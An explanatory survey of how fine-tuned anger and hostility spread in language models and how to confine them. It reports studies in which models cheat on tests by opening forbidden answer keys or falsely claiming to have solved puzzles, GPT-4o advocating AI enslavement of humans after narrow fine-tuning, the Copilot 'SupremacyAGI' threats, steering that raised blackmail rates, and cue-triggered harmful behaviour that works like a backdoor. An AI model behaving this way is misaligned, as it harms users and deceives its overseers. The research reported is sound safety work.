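# Confining fine-tuned hostility and emotion in language models: separate adapters, routing, constrained decoding and rule layers

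## What it means to confine a trained trait

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) and adding it to the text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train it to continue a huge amount of text from the internet. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that at this stage the network has no personality of its own and imitates whatever author the preceding text suggests. Further training on example conversations then gives it one steady character, which in most products is a polite assistant.

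Fine-tuning is a short, later round of training on a narrow set of examples, which shifts the weights of a model that can already write. Companies use it to set tone as well as to teach skills. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions customer service bots that have to sound formal, or witty, every time. Fine-tuning can work with very little data. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (Marquardt and Brule, 2025) found that fine-tuning made a small model answer in a natural spoken register more reliably than written instructions did, even with only 100 examples.

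The small model was fine-tuned with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. Fine-tuning changes only these extra weights, so an operator can later switch the adapter on or off. Most adapters use a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

A trait, in what follows, is a lasting disposition of a model's behaviour, such as anger, hostility or coldness, that the model acquired by fine-tuning. The base model is the model as it stood before that fine-tuning. (Elsewhere "base model" often means the raw network before it has any character. Here it may well be a finished, polite assistant.)

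### Why anyone would train hostility

Games are the most obvious reason. AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which a language model narrates whatever the player attempts, and its players kept complaining that current models were too nice to let a character fail or die. The company therefore trained a harsher model, *Wayfarer-12B*. According to its model card, half of the last training stage consisted of transcripts in which one language model narrated and another played until the story reached 8,000 tokens or the hero died. The resulting model is a pessimistic narrator of a cruel world, which is close to hostility but different from anger at the user.

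A trainee who has to handle angry customers learns little from a practice partner who apologises. In *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) built more realistic partners for police officers learning to calm people down. They trained LoRA adapters for five small models on transcripts of real encounters between police and civilians. Before training, one of the models responded to an order to stop resisting by asking the officer to calm down. After training, it shouted back in broken, colloquial sentences, and its realism score rose from about 35 to about 62 out of 100.

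Hostile models can also supply test and training data. Classifiers that detect abuse need examples of it, and standard models are reluctant to write them, as *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports of GPT-4 and Llama 3. Results on the quality of synthetic examples are mixed. *ToxiGAN* found them about as useful as real annotated data where real data are scarce. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*, trained models to clean up toxic text and got results up to 30% worse with synthetic data than with human-written data, because the machine-written insults drew on a small, repetitive vocabulary.

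Prompting an ordinary model to act hostile often works. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked leading models to play 800 fictional characters and scored their fidelity to each. The average fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, and the models tended to replace scheming with plain aggression. So prompted models can produce crude hostility but lack range. In *DeEscalWild*, prompting was also somewhat less realistic than fine-tuning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model prompted with examples, scored 55 for realism, against 62 for the best fine-tuned small model.

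Unlike prompted hostility, which disappears with the prompt, trained hostility stays in the weights, and every later request runs through those weights unless someone arranges otherwise. For example, AI Dungeon's help page *AI Models and their Differences* advises players who want a gentler story from Wayfarer's successor to delete "dungeon master" from their instructions and add phrases like "slice of life". It warns that even this may fail, because the model was trained exclusively to be challenging.

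### The question, and four untested remedies

In *Cross-Format Elicitation of Underlying Emotions in Large Language Models*, a final project for a Harvard course on AI safety in autumn 2025, Khan and Qin asked whether an emotional trait stays a local effect of the setting in which the model learned it or becomes a global mode that appears across chat, stories, blog posts and HTML. They fine-tuned a model to be angry, and anger learned in chat also appeared in the other formats.

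Khan and Qin end their poster by naming four possible ways to confine such behaviour to the contexts where it is wanted: adapter isolation, format-aware routing, constrained decoding and symbolic control layers. They tested none of them and did not explain what each would involve. The terms have fairly settled meanings elsewhere, and under those meanings the methods would confine a trait in three different places.

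One place to confine a trait is in the model's weights. A developer can train the model to show the trait only after a cue, which is a feature of the prompt such as a tag, topic or format. Alternatively, the developer can use adapter isolation, which puts the whole trait into an adapter and leaves the base model unchanged. With the adapter off, the base model runs exactly as it did before.

Something has to decide when to use an adapter, so a trait can also be confined at the point where the weights are chosen. A router decides which adapter, if any, to use for each request. A gate is a router that turns a single adapter on, off or partly on. AI Dungeon leaves the routing to its players, who use a menu to choose the harsh model or a gentle one called Hearthfire. It also offers an option to switch between models at random, which reduces repetition but doesn't confine the trait because it ignores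 what the player asked for. A format-aware router would choose automatically, based on the format of the request.

The last approach leaves the hostile weights active and limits what comes out. Constrained decoding blocks, at each generation step, every token that would break a given grammar or schema, so a model that must return a date can return only a date. A symbolic control layer is a set of explicit rules or program code outside the model. It can stop a reply before it reaches the user, or act earlier on the model's input or the actions it may take. Both methods leave the disposition in place but restrict its expression, even when the router has made a mistake.

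### Leak rate and retention

To compare such measures, one first has to define the trait's intended context, which is the product, format, user group or task in which the developer wants the trait. Hasan and colleagues specify controlled educational simulation and rule out use in surveillance, predictive policing or profiling. People have to follow this rule, because the model itself does not detect where it is running.

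The leak rate is the share of replies outside the intended context that show the trait. Retention is how strongly the trait still appears inside the intended context once a containment measure is in place. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a studio uses one model both to voice a villain and to answer questions at its help desk.

| Version of the model | Hostile replies in villain scenes | Hostile replies at the help desk (leak rate) |
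|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4% | 0.2% |
| Hostile fine-tune, no containment | 90% | 40% |
| Same, with a politeness filter on every reply | 3% | 0.2% |
| Same, with a router that sometimes errs | 85% | 3% |

The politeness filter has a lower leak rate than the router, but it also removes the villain's hostility, a result the studio could have had by never training the villain. The router keeps nearly all of the hostility where the studio wants it (85% of villain replies, compared with 90% before) but lets some rude answers reach customers. Whether its 3% leak rate is tolerable depends on volume, since a million help-desk replies would include 30,000 rude ones.

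The first row matters as well, because a base model is occasionally curt, or looks so to whoever is scoring, and no containment measure should have to bring the score below that baseline. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, account for the baseline when they search for ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. They count a dataset as having such an effect only if the fine-tuned model's score lies above the 95% confidence interval for the same model before training.

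A leak rate also depends on which outside requests the tester sends. If the trait appears in stories but never in HTML, an average over both understates the leak rate for stories and overstates it for HTML.

### Leakage and elicitation

The leak rate measures accidents, in which someone asks an ordinary question and gets a hostile answer, so Khan and Qin used neutral test prompts. Such accidents are hard to predict by reading the training data. Ye and colleagues showed machine learning researchers examples from 64 datasets. In 63% of trials, the researchers correctly picked a behaviour that the data would induce, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was right in 86%.

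Elicitation is deliberate. In February 2024, users found that they could make Microsoft's Copilot demand worship and threaten them by asking whether they could still call it Copilot instead of "SupremacyAGI". *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) describes a systematic version in which an auditing model tries to make the assistant respond angrily by talking over it, condescending to it or misrepresenting what it said. The auditor has instructions to avoid role-play, because playing an angry character in a story would not show that the assistant itself responds angrily.

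A confinement measure can work well against accidental leaks and badly against deliberate provocation. If each prompt has an independent 1% chance of drawing a hostile reply, a user who sends 300 prompts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting at least one, even without any skill, while a user who knows the cue that triggers hostility needs only one prompt.

### Scoring tone with a judge model

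Counting hostile replies by hand soon becomes impractical, so most studies use a judge model, a second language model that scores the first one's replies. The tester gives the judge a reply, a definition of the trait and a scale, which for anger often runs from 0 to 100, and the judge returns a score. Averaging the scores gives an intensity. An average of 20 could mean that every reply was slightly irritable, or that one in five was furious and the rest were calm. To get a leak rate, which is a share of replies, the tester has to choose a cut-off score, and the rate depends on that choice.

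*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten judge models, each with several prompts and scales, against human ratings of about 500 sentences for toxicity and as many for sentiment. On a scale from 1 to 7, the toxicity judges' average scores differed from the human average by 0.16 points, while those of two widely used toxicity classifiers differed by 0.82 and 1.03. This is reassuring for averages over many replies. The toxicity judges were less accurate on single sentences, where 83% of them were off by more than half a point per item, compared with 3% of the sentiment judges. Two judges' average toxicity scores could also differ by as much as 1.08 points. The study left out the most toxic sentences to spare its raters, so it provides little evidence about extreme hostility.

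Fine scales such as 0–100 did somewhat better there than coarse ones. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that scores matched human ratings most closely on a 0–5 scale, but it used different tasks, so the best scale looks unsettled.

Small error rates do more damage than one might expect, because leaks are rare. Let *h* be the true share of hostile replies, *t* the share of hostile replies that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The measured leak rate is then

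*m* = *t* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*).

If 1% of replies are hostile, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will report a rate of 5.9%. More than four fifths of the replies it flags will be false alarms. A worse problem is that the false-positive rate, *f*, may differ between contexts. If *f* is 8% in chat and 2% in HTML, a model that is never hostile will appear hostile more often in chat, by six percentage points.

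A language model judge can mistake direct address for toxicity. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Claude Haiku label 1.25 million news comments that people had also labeled. Among comments that people considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. Individual human raters flagged 6% and 10%. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so toxicity appeared to rise with depth in Haiku's labels, while it fell slightly in the human labels. Correcting for Haiku's overall error rates made the false trend more than twice as steep. Chat replies address the reader far more than HTML pages do, so the same bias could distort comparisons between formats. It may not carry over fully, because Yue and Vance did not find it in dialogues between people and chatbots.

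Part of the difficulty is that the traits themselves have unclear boundaries. In *TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026), human annotators correctly named the emotion in rewritten maths problems 87% of the time overall but only 55% of the time for anger, which they confused with disgust. It is also unclear whether quoted abuse counts as hostility, which matters when the intended context is fiction. The judge prompt in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) has to state that reporting someone else's insult without endorsing it is not abusive.

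Some precautions take little effort. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three different judge models cut the deviation from human toxicity ratings by 35%. Ye and colleagues use separate judges to guide their search and to do the final scoring, because a search can overfit to the judge that guides it. A containment measure tuned against one judge should likewise be scored by others. Human raters should also check a sample of replies from every context, including those with middling scores. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) checked its judge on pairs in which one text had scored below 20 and the other above 70, but mild leakage would mostly score between those values.

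## How far trained hostility spreads

Khan and Qin trained anger into a model in one text format at a time, then looked for it in all the others. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model from Meta. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, wrote the training data. Each dataset had 600 examples, covering 12 topics with 5 subtopics each and 10 examples per subtopic.

Four of the seven datasets consisted of chats: one with both speakers neutral, one with only the user angry, one with only the assistant angry, and one with both angry. For the other three, GPT-4o rewrote the conversations as short stories with an angry character, blog posts by an angry author, and HTML (the code of web pages) with angry content. All seven covered the same subject matter, so a difference between models trained on different datasets should come from the format or from who was angry.

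Khan and Qin used LoRA to fine-tune a separate model on each dataset. For the chats, they trained the models to predict only the assistant's words, so a model that saw a furious user and a calm assistant learned to produce only the calm replies. They then gave every model neutral prompts in every format, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rated the anger of the answers from 0 to 100.

Anger spread furthest when the model was trained on chats in which only the assistant was angry. It spread less from stories, blog posts and HTML, and transfer between two formats could be stronger in one direction than the other. Anger spread least to HTML. Overall, the format of the training data mattered more than the format of the test prompt, and Khan and Qin conclude that the model learns anger mostly independently of format.

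The weaker spread of hostility to HTML is hard to interpret. Much of a web page's code is markup, which has no tone, so there are fewer words in which anger could appear. Some judge models are also biased against direct address, which is more common in chat, and this could widen the gap. Either effect would make HTML look calmer than chat even if the model were equally hostile in both.

Khan and Qin also tested whether anger stays with a subject. Three more datasets of 600 conversations, on maths, on STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and on general knowledge, each paired a neutral user with an angry assistant. The average anger scores were:

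| Subject of the training data | Anger on maths questions | Anger on STEM questions | Anger on general-knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 96.80 | 94.70 | 93.10 |
| STEM | 83.35 | 83.65 | 82.45 |
| General knowledge | 87.15 | 85.95 | 84.95 |

Anger trained on one subject appeared almost undiminished in the others, and the distance between subjects hardly seems to matter. The maths model's anger score dropped by less than 4 points on general-knowledge questions, and the STEM model's three scores lie within 1.2 points of each other. Khan and Qin see a slight trend towards less anger in more distant subjects, but the last row contradicts this, since the model trained on general knowledge was least angry about general knowledge.

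This is perhaps unsurprising, because every training example had an angry assistant and none showed a calm answer to a question on another subject. The rule "be angry" fits such data as well as "be angry about maths" and is simpler.

The experiment covers one small model, one emotion and one judge, and the poster gives no error bars. The spread across topics is still almost certainly real, because judge error could not plausibly raise calm answers to an average score of 85, but the ranking of the formats is less certain.

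Other work on the same Llama model suggests why formats might differ. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) trained it to express emotions such as anger, fear and joy. One of the better fine-tuned versions showed the intended emotion in about 74% of open-ended answers. When asked to choose its current emotion from a list, it chose the intended one only 47% of the time, whereas models given a written instruction to be emotional did so every time. Testing with only the multiple-choice question would have badly underestimated the effect of the training, so a low anger score in a restrictive format is weak evidence that the anger is gone.

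### Emergent misalignment

The trait that spread in these experiments was the one in the training data. Emergent misalignment is stranger because a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples then misbehaves in ways the examples never showed.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. They described the results in a preprint in February 2025, which *Nature* published in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It answered philosophical questions with claims such as that humans should be enslaved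 by AI, and sometimes gave harmful or violent advice in response to other questions. According to Nature Asia's English release, the effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers more often when they asked the model to reply in JSON, a notation for structured data, or in Python code. Such replies resemble the insecure code in the training data, which may cue the misaligned behavior. Khan and Qin's finding for HTML after training on chat therefore does not show that structured formats are safe in general.

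Most studies of the effect report a single rate of misaligned answers, which leaves open how much of the misbehaviour is hostility. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, scored abusive and toxic content separately, along with seven other behaviours such as deception and dangerous advice. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, and they left out test items from the subject of the training data. If a behaviour occurs at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r′* afterwards, its shift is

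Δ = (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now shows the behaviour every time. A rise from 10% to 55%, for example, gives a shift of 0.5. Averaged over the datasets, the shifts were:

| Model | All eight behaviours | Abusive and toxic content |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.644 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.311 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.178 |
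| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.173 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.162 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.191 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Fine-tuned models that produce more abusive content also tend to misbehave more in other ways. The misalignment rate on the eight questions that most studies borrow from Betley and colleagues explains 76% of the variation in abusive content between fine-tuned models, compared with 28% of the variation in deception.

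The table probably overstates accidental rudeness. The test prompts target each behaviour, so a prompt in the abuse set is more likely to draw abuse than a question about a delivery date. Fine-tuning also made some models less capable. Ministral lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its high score in the table may reflect reduced ability rather than hostility.

The models differed widely, and size doesn't explain the differences. The two newest models changed least, but Domingues and colleagues found no consistent trend with release date. Qwen3.8-27B's architecture may explain its result. Most of its layers don't use attention, the usual mechanism for passing information between words, and the LoRA adapters changed attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so small gaps between neighbouring models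 are weak evidence of a real difference.

### Character, swearing and threats

A developer who trains a villain usually wants a personality rather than insecure code, and personality seems to spread more readily than bad content. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance in character, as evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on these answers and, separately for comparison, on incorrect advice with no particular character behind it.

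The evil models scored far higher for malicious intent on unrelated questions than the models trained on incorrect advice, which stayed near zero. Evil training also barely changed scores on a broad knowledge test, whereas training on incorrect advice lowered them. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that the evil models had acquired a disposition and not merely deteriorated.

The contrast may be too sharp. Domingues and colleagues got misaligned answers to 18% of the standard questions after training on incorrect financial advice, so incorrect advice can do more harm than it did here. When Su and colleagues tested their three characters on new subjects, evil came through much more weakly than sycophancy and fabrication. Their misalignment score also does not count answers that are merely rude, so a model that had become curt and contemptuous without recommending anything harmful would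 have passed.

The blog post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* is mainly about rudeness and describes an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To make the training data, a language model rewrote ordinary answers about Wikipedia topics, adding frequent swearing but keeping the facts the same. Two models then screened the rewrites for other faults, including hostility towards the reader, which left about 2,000 answers for training.

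Fine-tuning on profane rewrites of clean answers produced a model that was sometimes hostile to its users. A user who wrote only that they were bored got an insult, then a gruff offer of help. The experimenter read the 75 answers that the judge model had rated worst and considered 10 of them clearly malicious and 2 selfish. A model trained on the clean originals gave no malicious answers. Most of the 75 sounded like a person who swears a lot, sometimes an unpleasant one, and lacked the cartoonish evil of models trained on insecure code.

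One person made these counts by reading the outputs, and family members checked ten of the verdicts. A human had to read them because the judge penalised profanity even in harmless text. It gave a harmless but foul-mouthed description of the Svalbard seed vault 10 points out of 100. Telling the judge to ignore profanity reduced this bias but did not remove it. Anyone who measures how far a coarse persona spreads will have the same problem.

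Training data that is neither coarse nor hostile can still push a model toward hostility or distress. Ye and colleagues searched for innocent-looking datasets that would train models to behave in particular ways, including threatening the user and acting distressed. For every behaviour they tried, they found at least 517 datasets that worked, each with about 150 examples. A model trained on one of these, a set of everyday questions and answers, responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. Of all the datasets, 72% also worked on five other models. However, the effects were often modest, and some disappeared when they repeated the training.

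### Training for calm

Calm spreads, as bad temper does. *Gemma Needs Help* tested how models react when a user keeps rejecting their answers. By the eighth turn, more than 70% of replies from Google's Gemma 3 27B scored at least 5 out of 10 for frustration. The share was below 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

The remedy was direct preference optimisation, a kind of fine-tuning that uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Training on only 280 pairs, all about number puzzles with no solution, cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. That average also covered tests with factual questions and ordinary user requests, which were unlike anything in the training set. Ordinary fine-tuning on 650 calm answers failed even on the puzzles, perhaps because it included no examples of what to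 avoid.

The calmer model still produced highly frustrated continuations 38% of the time when the test started it in the middle of a reply that was already falling apart. The result also concerns frustration and despair more than anger, the only negative emotion on which Gemma did not score highest.

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (October 2026) examined whether such training changes a model's reaction to rejection or its behaviour in general. They trained several adapters for the same Gemma model. One was trained on 6,000 of the model's own correct solutions to school maths problems, narrated calmly, and 1,500 episodes in which the model found and fixed a planted error. Others were trained with neutral narration, towards a joyful character, or on documents that present failure in a kinder light.

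Each test conversation ended with a chance to misbehave, such as opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. Without an adapter, the model misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies from the user and 65% after seven rejections. To compare versions of the model, Jhaveri and colleagues gave each one the same conversations, word for word, including the original model's replies, so an adapter could not lower the misbehavior rate by making earlier replies calmer.

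| Adapter | Change in misbehaviour after seven rejections (percentage points) | Part of the change specific to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Calm narration with error review | −18.5 | −3.8 |
| Neutral narration with error review | −16.3 | +2.0 |
| Calm narration without error review | −11.7 | +2.6 |
| Joyful character | −29.2 | −12.5 |
| Documents reframing failure | −39.1 | −18.7 |

The last column is the change after rejections minus the change after neutral replies. For the three narration adapters, this difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so nearly all of their improvement also appeared after neutral replies. Neutral narration lowered frustration about as much as calm narration, so the narration did not need to be calm. The joyful character and the reframing documents reduced the specific reaction to rejection, but they also made the model worse at correcting errors.

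The experiment used one model, and only the narration adapters had more than one training run. Jhaveri and colleagues also made the comparison between rejection and neutral conversations only after the experiment. Still, these adapters mostly changed the model's behavior everywhere, so training a model to react differently in one situation may also change its conduct in others.

### A shared direction inside the model

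One explanation of the spread is that fine-tuning can strengthen a representation of anger that the base model has already learned. The pretraining data includes text by many angry authors, and the model needs some internal representation of their anger to predict their next words.

In this account the representation is a direction. While a model processes text, each layer holds a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers collect the activations for angry texts and for calm ones and subtract one average from the other. The difference, *v*, points from calm to angry. They can then replace the activations *h* at some layer with

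*h′* = *h* + β × *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v* and β sets the strength. This is called steering. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered models in this way with moderate strength at two middle layers, the intended emotion appeared in about 75% of open-ended answers, roughly as often as after fine-tuning.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 600 angry maths answers. A single shift in the activations towards anger makes all 600 more likely, so training is likely to produce this shift before it produces 600 separate adjustments or a rule specific to maths. The shift then affects stories and blog posts too, because the model uses the same direction for anger in every context.

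There is causal evidence for parts of this. Jhaveri and colleagues cite an experiment in which steering a model towards desperation raised its rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22% to 72%. In Qwen2.5 models, erasing the direction behind emergent misalignment cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10% after one openly harmful fine-tune, so something else must account for the remaining half. *Gemma Needs Help* hints at where the disposition sits in the network. Adapters on layers 30 to 35 alone calmed the model almost as well as adapters on every layer, while adapters from layer 40 onwards did little. The change apparently has to come before the final layers, which determine the wording.

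The account also fits the experiments on character. Answers written in an evil voice suggest a particular kind of author much more clearly than incorrect advice does, since honest people make mistakes too. Profanity suggests a different author, coarse and occasionally nasty, and the model in the profanity experiment became roughly like that. If the account is right, a developer might suppress the direction, or add it artificially during training so that training is less likely to build it into the weights.

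Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. As Domingues and colleagues point out, some attribute it to the intent implied by the training data, and others to properties of the training process. The two groups have tested their explanations on different models and data, so the results don't yet show which is right.

### Geometric limits on local edits

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues explain the spread without invoking a persona. All of a model's outputs depend on the same weights, so changing the output for one input tends to change the outputs for others. How much they change depends on the gradient of each output, which measures how far that output would move if each weight changed slightly.

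In a toy model with invented numbers, each input is a pair (*a*, *b*), and the model's anger is *w*₁ × *a* + *w*₂ × *b*, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are its weights. A developer trains on the single input (1, 0) to raise the model's anger on that input by 1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, raises *w*₁ by 1 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged. Anger then stays the same on (0, 1), rises by 0.6 on (0.6, 0.8), and rises by 6 on (6, 8), which is much further from the training input. The overlap between an input's gradient and the direction in which the weights moved determines the spillover, so distance from the training input is a poor guide to it.

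Awasthi and colleagues prove a version of this for larger, non-linear models. They define spillover, *S*, as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on inputs outside the training set. Under certain smoothness conditions,

*S* ≥ *c* × (γ × *R* / σ)².

*R* is the gap before training between the model's outputs on the training examples and the desired outputs. σ is the most that the model's outputs on those examples can respond to a small change in the weights, relative to the size of the change, and *c* is a constant. The overlap, γ, is a lower bound on the typical response of the outside outputs to a step of length one in every direction in weight space that the gradients of the training examples span.

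The proof multiplies two lower bounds. The weights must move by at least about *R*/σ to close the gap, and each unit of movement within the spanned directions changes the outside outputs by at least γ. With few training examples, gradient descent keeps nearly all of the movement within those directions. A smaller learning rate or a penalty on large weight changes doesn't help, because closing the gap still requires the same movement in the same directions. The bound allows an edit to stay local only if γ is close to zero.

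This result applies to language models only by analogy, though the analogy has some mathematical support. The theorem assumes a small training set and a squared-error objective, which language models don't use. As the training set grows, it spans more directions, the least responsive of them responds less, and the bound weakens. Awasthi and colleagues checked the result only on linear and simple non-linear models. The bound also concerns the amount of change, not its kind, so it would hold equally if training on angry maths answers had made the stories duller.

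The two accounts are compatible. If angry answers in every format depend on one internal direction, the gradients for angry chats and angry stories will overlap, and the theorem then describes how the hostility spreads. The accounts do suggest different remedies. If the persona direction is the main cause, the natural remedy is to find and suppress it. The geometric account instead favors keeping the new weights separate from the old ones, so that the new weights can be left out when an outside request arrives.

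### The dispute over robustness

In 2026, several groups questioned how reliable the evidence for emergent misalignment is. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same set of model answers with different judge models and slightly different rules, such as whether a score exactly on the cut-off counts as misaligned. The reported misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

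Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on odd but harmless material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on answers with toilet themes, 4.52% did. They conclude that a rate of a few per cent may result from training on unusual data of any kind, harmful or not.

That conclusion is a reason to discount many small effects in this literature, but it casts much less doubt on the 20% that Betley and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. One can also read the results from the harmless datasets in the opposite way, because the persona account predicts that a model trained on toilet themes will turn crass. On that reading, the 4.52% is a weak case of the phenomenon, and using it as the baseline hides part of the effect.

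Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) make a different objection in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The first round misaligned the model, as in earlier work, and about 40 safe examples seemed to cure it. The cure seemed permanent when the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, because the second round of risky advice then had little effect. When they matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again.

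The apparent immunity therefore came from an accident of the data, which undermines claims that a little good data permanently repairs a model. Rao and colleagues still reproduced the spread itself, and it was, if anything, harder to remove after the correction. They did not find the sudden change in the adapter weights that earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment, so watching the weights may not reveal when it begins. Their experiments used one model and mainly one dataset.

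The best evidence that the effect is real comes from the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the critique by Gupta and colleagues. The benchmark does several things that Gupta and colleagues called for. It uses 3,202 test items, where many studies use fewer than 50, along with two judges from different companies and separate tests of general ability. For 12 of its 13 datasets, it also includes a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers. The controls barely changed, while most of the models trained on bad answers clearly did.

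The benchmark also partly supports the sceptics. Training on its insecure-code dataset, the kind of data that started the field, produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models on the eight standard questions, although it made them somewhat more discriminatory on the larger test. Whether narrow training causes broad misbehaviour evidently depends a great deal on the model and the data, so a figure from GPT-4o is weak evidence about another model.

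Directly trained anger differs from misalignment that emerges unexpectedly. All 600 training examples for Khan and Qin's models showed an angry assistant, so extending that anger to other subjects was a smaller step than going from insecure code to advocating the enslavement of humanity. Average scores were above 80, so the choice of cut-off is unlikely to change the conclusion. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero shift doesn't show that it would confine directly trained anger to one subject, because that result concerns only unexpected side effects.

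## Training the trait to appear only after a cue

The simplest way to confine a trait is through the training data alone. A developer puts a cue into every training prompt whose answer shows the trait, then fine-tunes one set of weights, hoping that the model will show the trait only when the cue is present. The games studio with a hostile villain would add a fixed line to every request from a villain scene and leave it out of help-desk requests. This method needs no second model, router or filter, so a more elaborate one is worth using only if it confines the trait better.

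The training examples largely determine what the model does after the exact cue. But training also changes the model's answers to an unlimited number of prompts that slightly resemble the cue, in ways the developer did not choose.

### A tag in every training prompt

The simplest version of this method uses no examples of good behaviour. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three open-weight models only on harmful medical advice. Each training prompt ended with an instruction to reply only within start and end tags, and each harmful answer was enclosed in those tags. The training data included no answers to untagged questions.

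Saxena then asked the models eight open questions, none of them medical, such as how to make a quick buck. GPT-4o judged how many answers were misaligned:

| Model | Without the tag instruction | With the tag instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Saxena gives a baseline of 9.5 to 23.5% for emergent misalignment from such data. The models misbehaved at about that rate with the tag instruction and hardly at all without it. Adding good, untagged medical answers to the training set changed little, probably because the models already behaved well before fine-tuning. Training only had to change their answers to tagged prompts, so it didn't need examples of good behaviour without the tag.

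Rewording the cue weakened it in one experiment but had no consistent effect in another. In the first, a Qwen model gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time after the original instruction, 11.2% after an instruction to "wrap your entire response" between the tags, and 10.0% after a bare instruction to use them. In the second, the training prompts told the model to begin its reply with "it looks like a duck". That cue produced misaligned answers 17.5% of the time, compared with 17.5% for "it walks like a duck", 23.8% for "it quacks like a duck" and 15.0% for "it's probably a duck".

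Saxena concludes that the models respond to the meaning of the cue rather than its exact wording. The tests don't fully separate the two, because both rewordings of the tag instruction still contain the tags and every duck variant still contains the duck. Either way, a cue that tolerates rewording will still work after a small change to the studio's template, but a customer can also set it off by accident.

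The boundary was less clean for other kinds of harmful advice, again without any good examples:

| Model | Finance, no cue | Finance, cue | Extreme sports, no cue | Extreme sports, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 16.25% | 40.00% | 2.50% | 25.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.75% | 21.25% | 1.25% | 8.75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.25% | 32.50% | 2.50% | 26.25% |

These figures probably come from fewer answers than the medical ones. Saxena reports 400 answers per condition, which would make every rate a multiple of 0.25%. But all twelve rates in the table are also multiples of 1.25%, as are the duck rates after allowing for rounding. Only about one in five multiples of 0.25% is also a multiple of 1.25%, which suggests that there were 80 answers per condition. If so, Llama gave 17 misaligned finance answers with the cue and 11 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The higher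 rate for "quacks" than for "looks", which Saxena takes as a sign of generalisation, would be 19 answers against 14.

The finance leak is too large to be chance, at least for Qwen. Without the cue, Qwen gave about 13 misaligned answers in 80 after finance training and none in 400 after medical training. Saxena argues that ideas like risk and return appear throughout general knowledge, so a model can't easily isolate bad financial advice. The test may also contribute, because one of its eight questions, the quick-buck question, asks for financial advice. A model that failed only that question, but failed it every time, would give misaligned answers 12.5% of the time.

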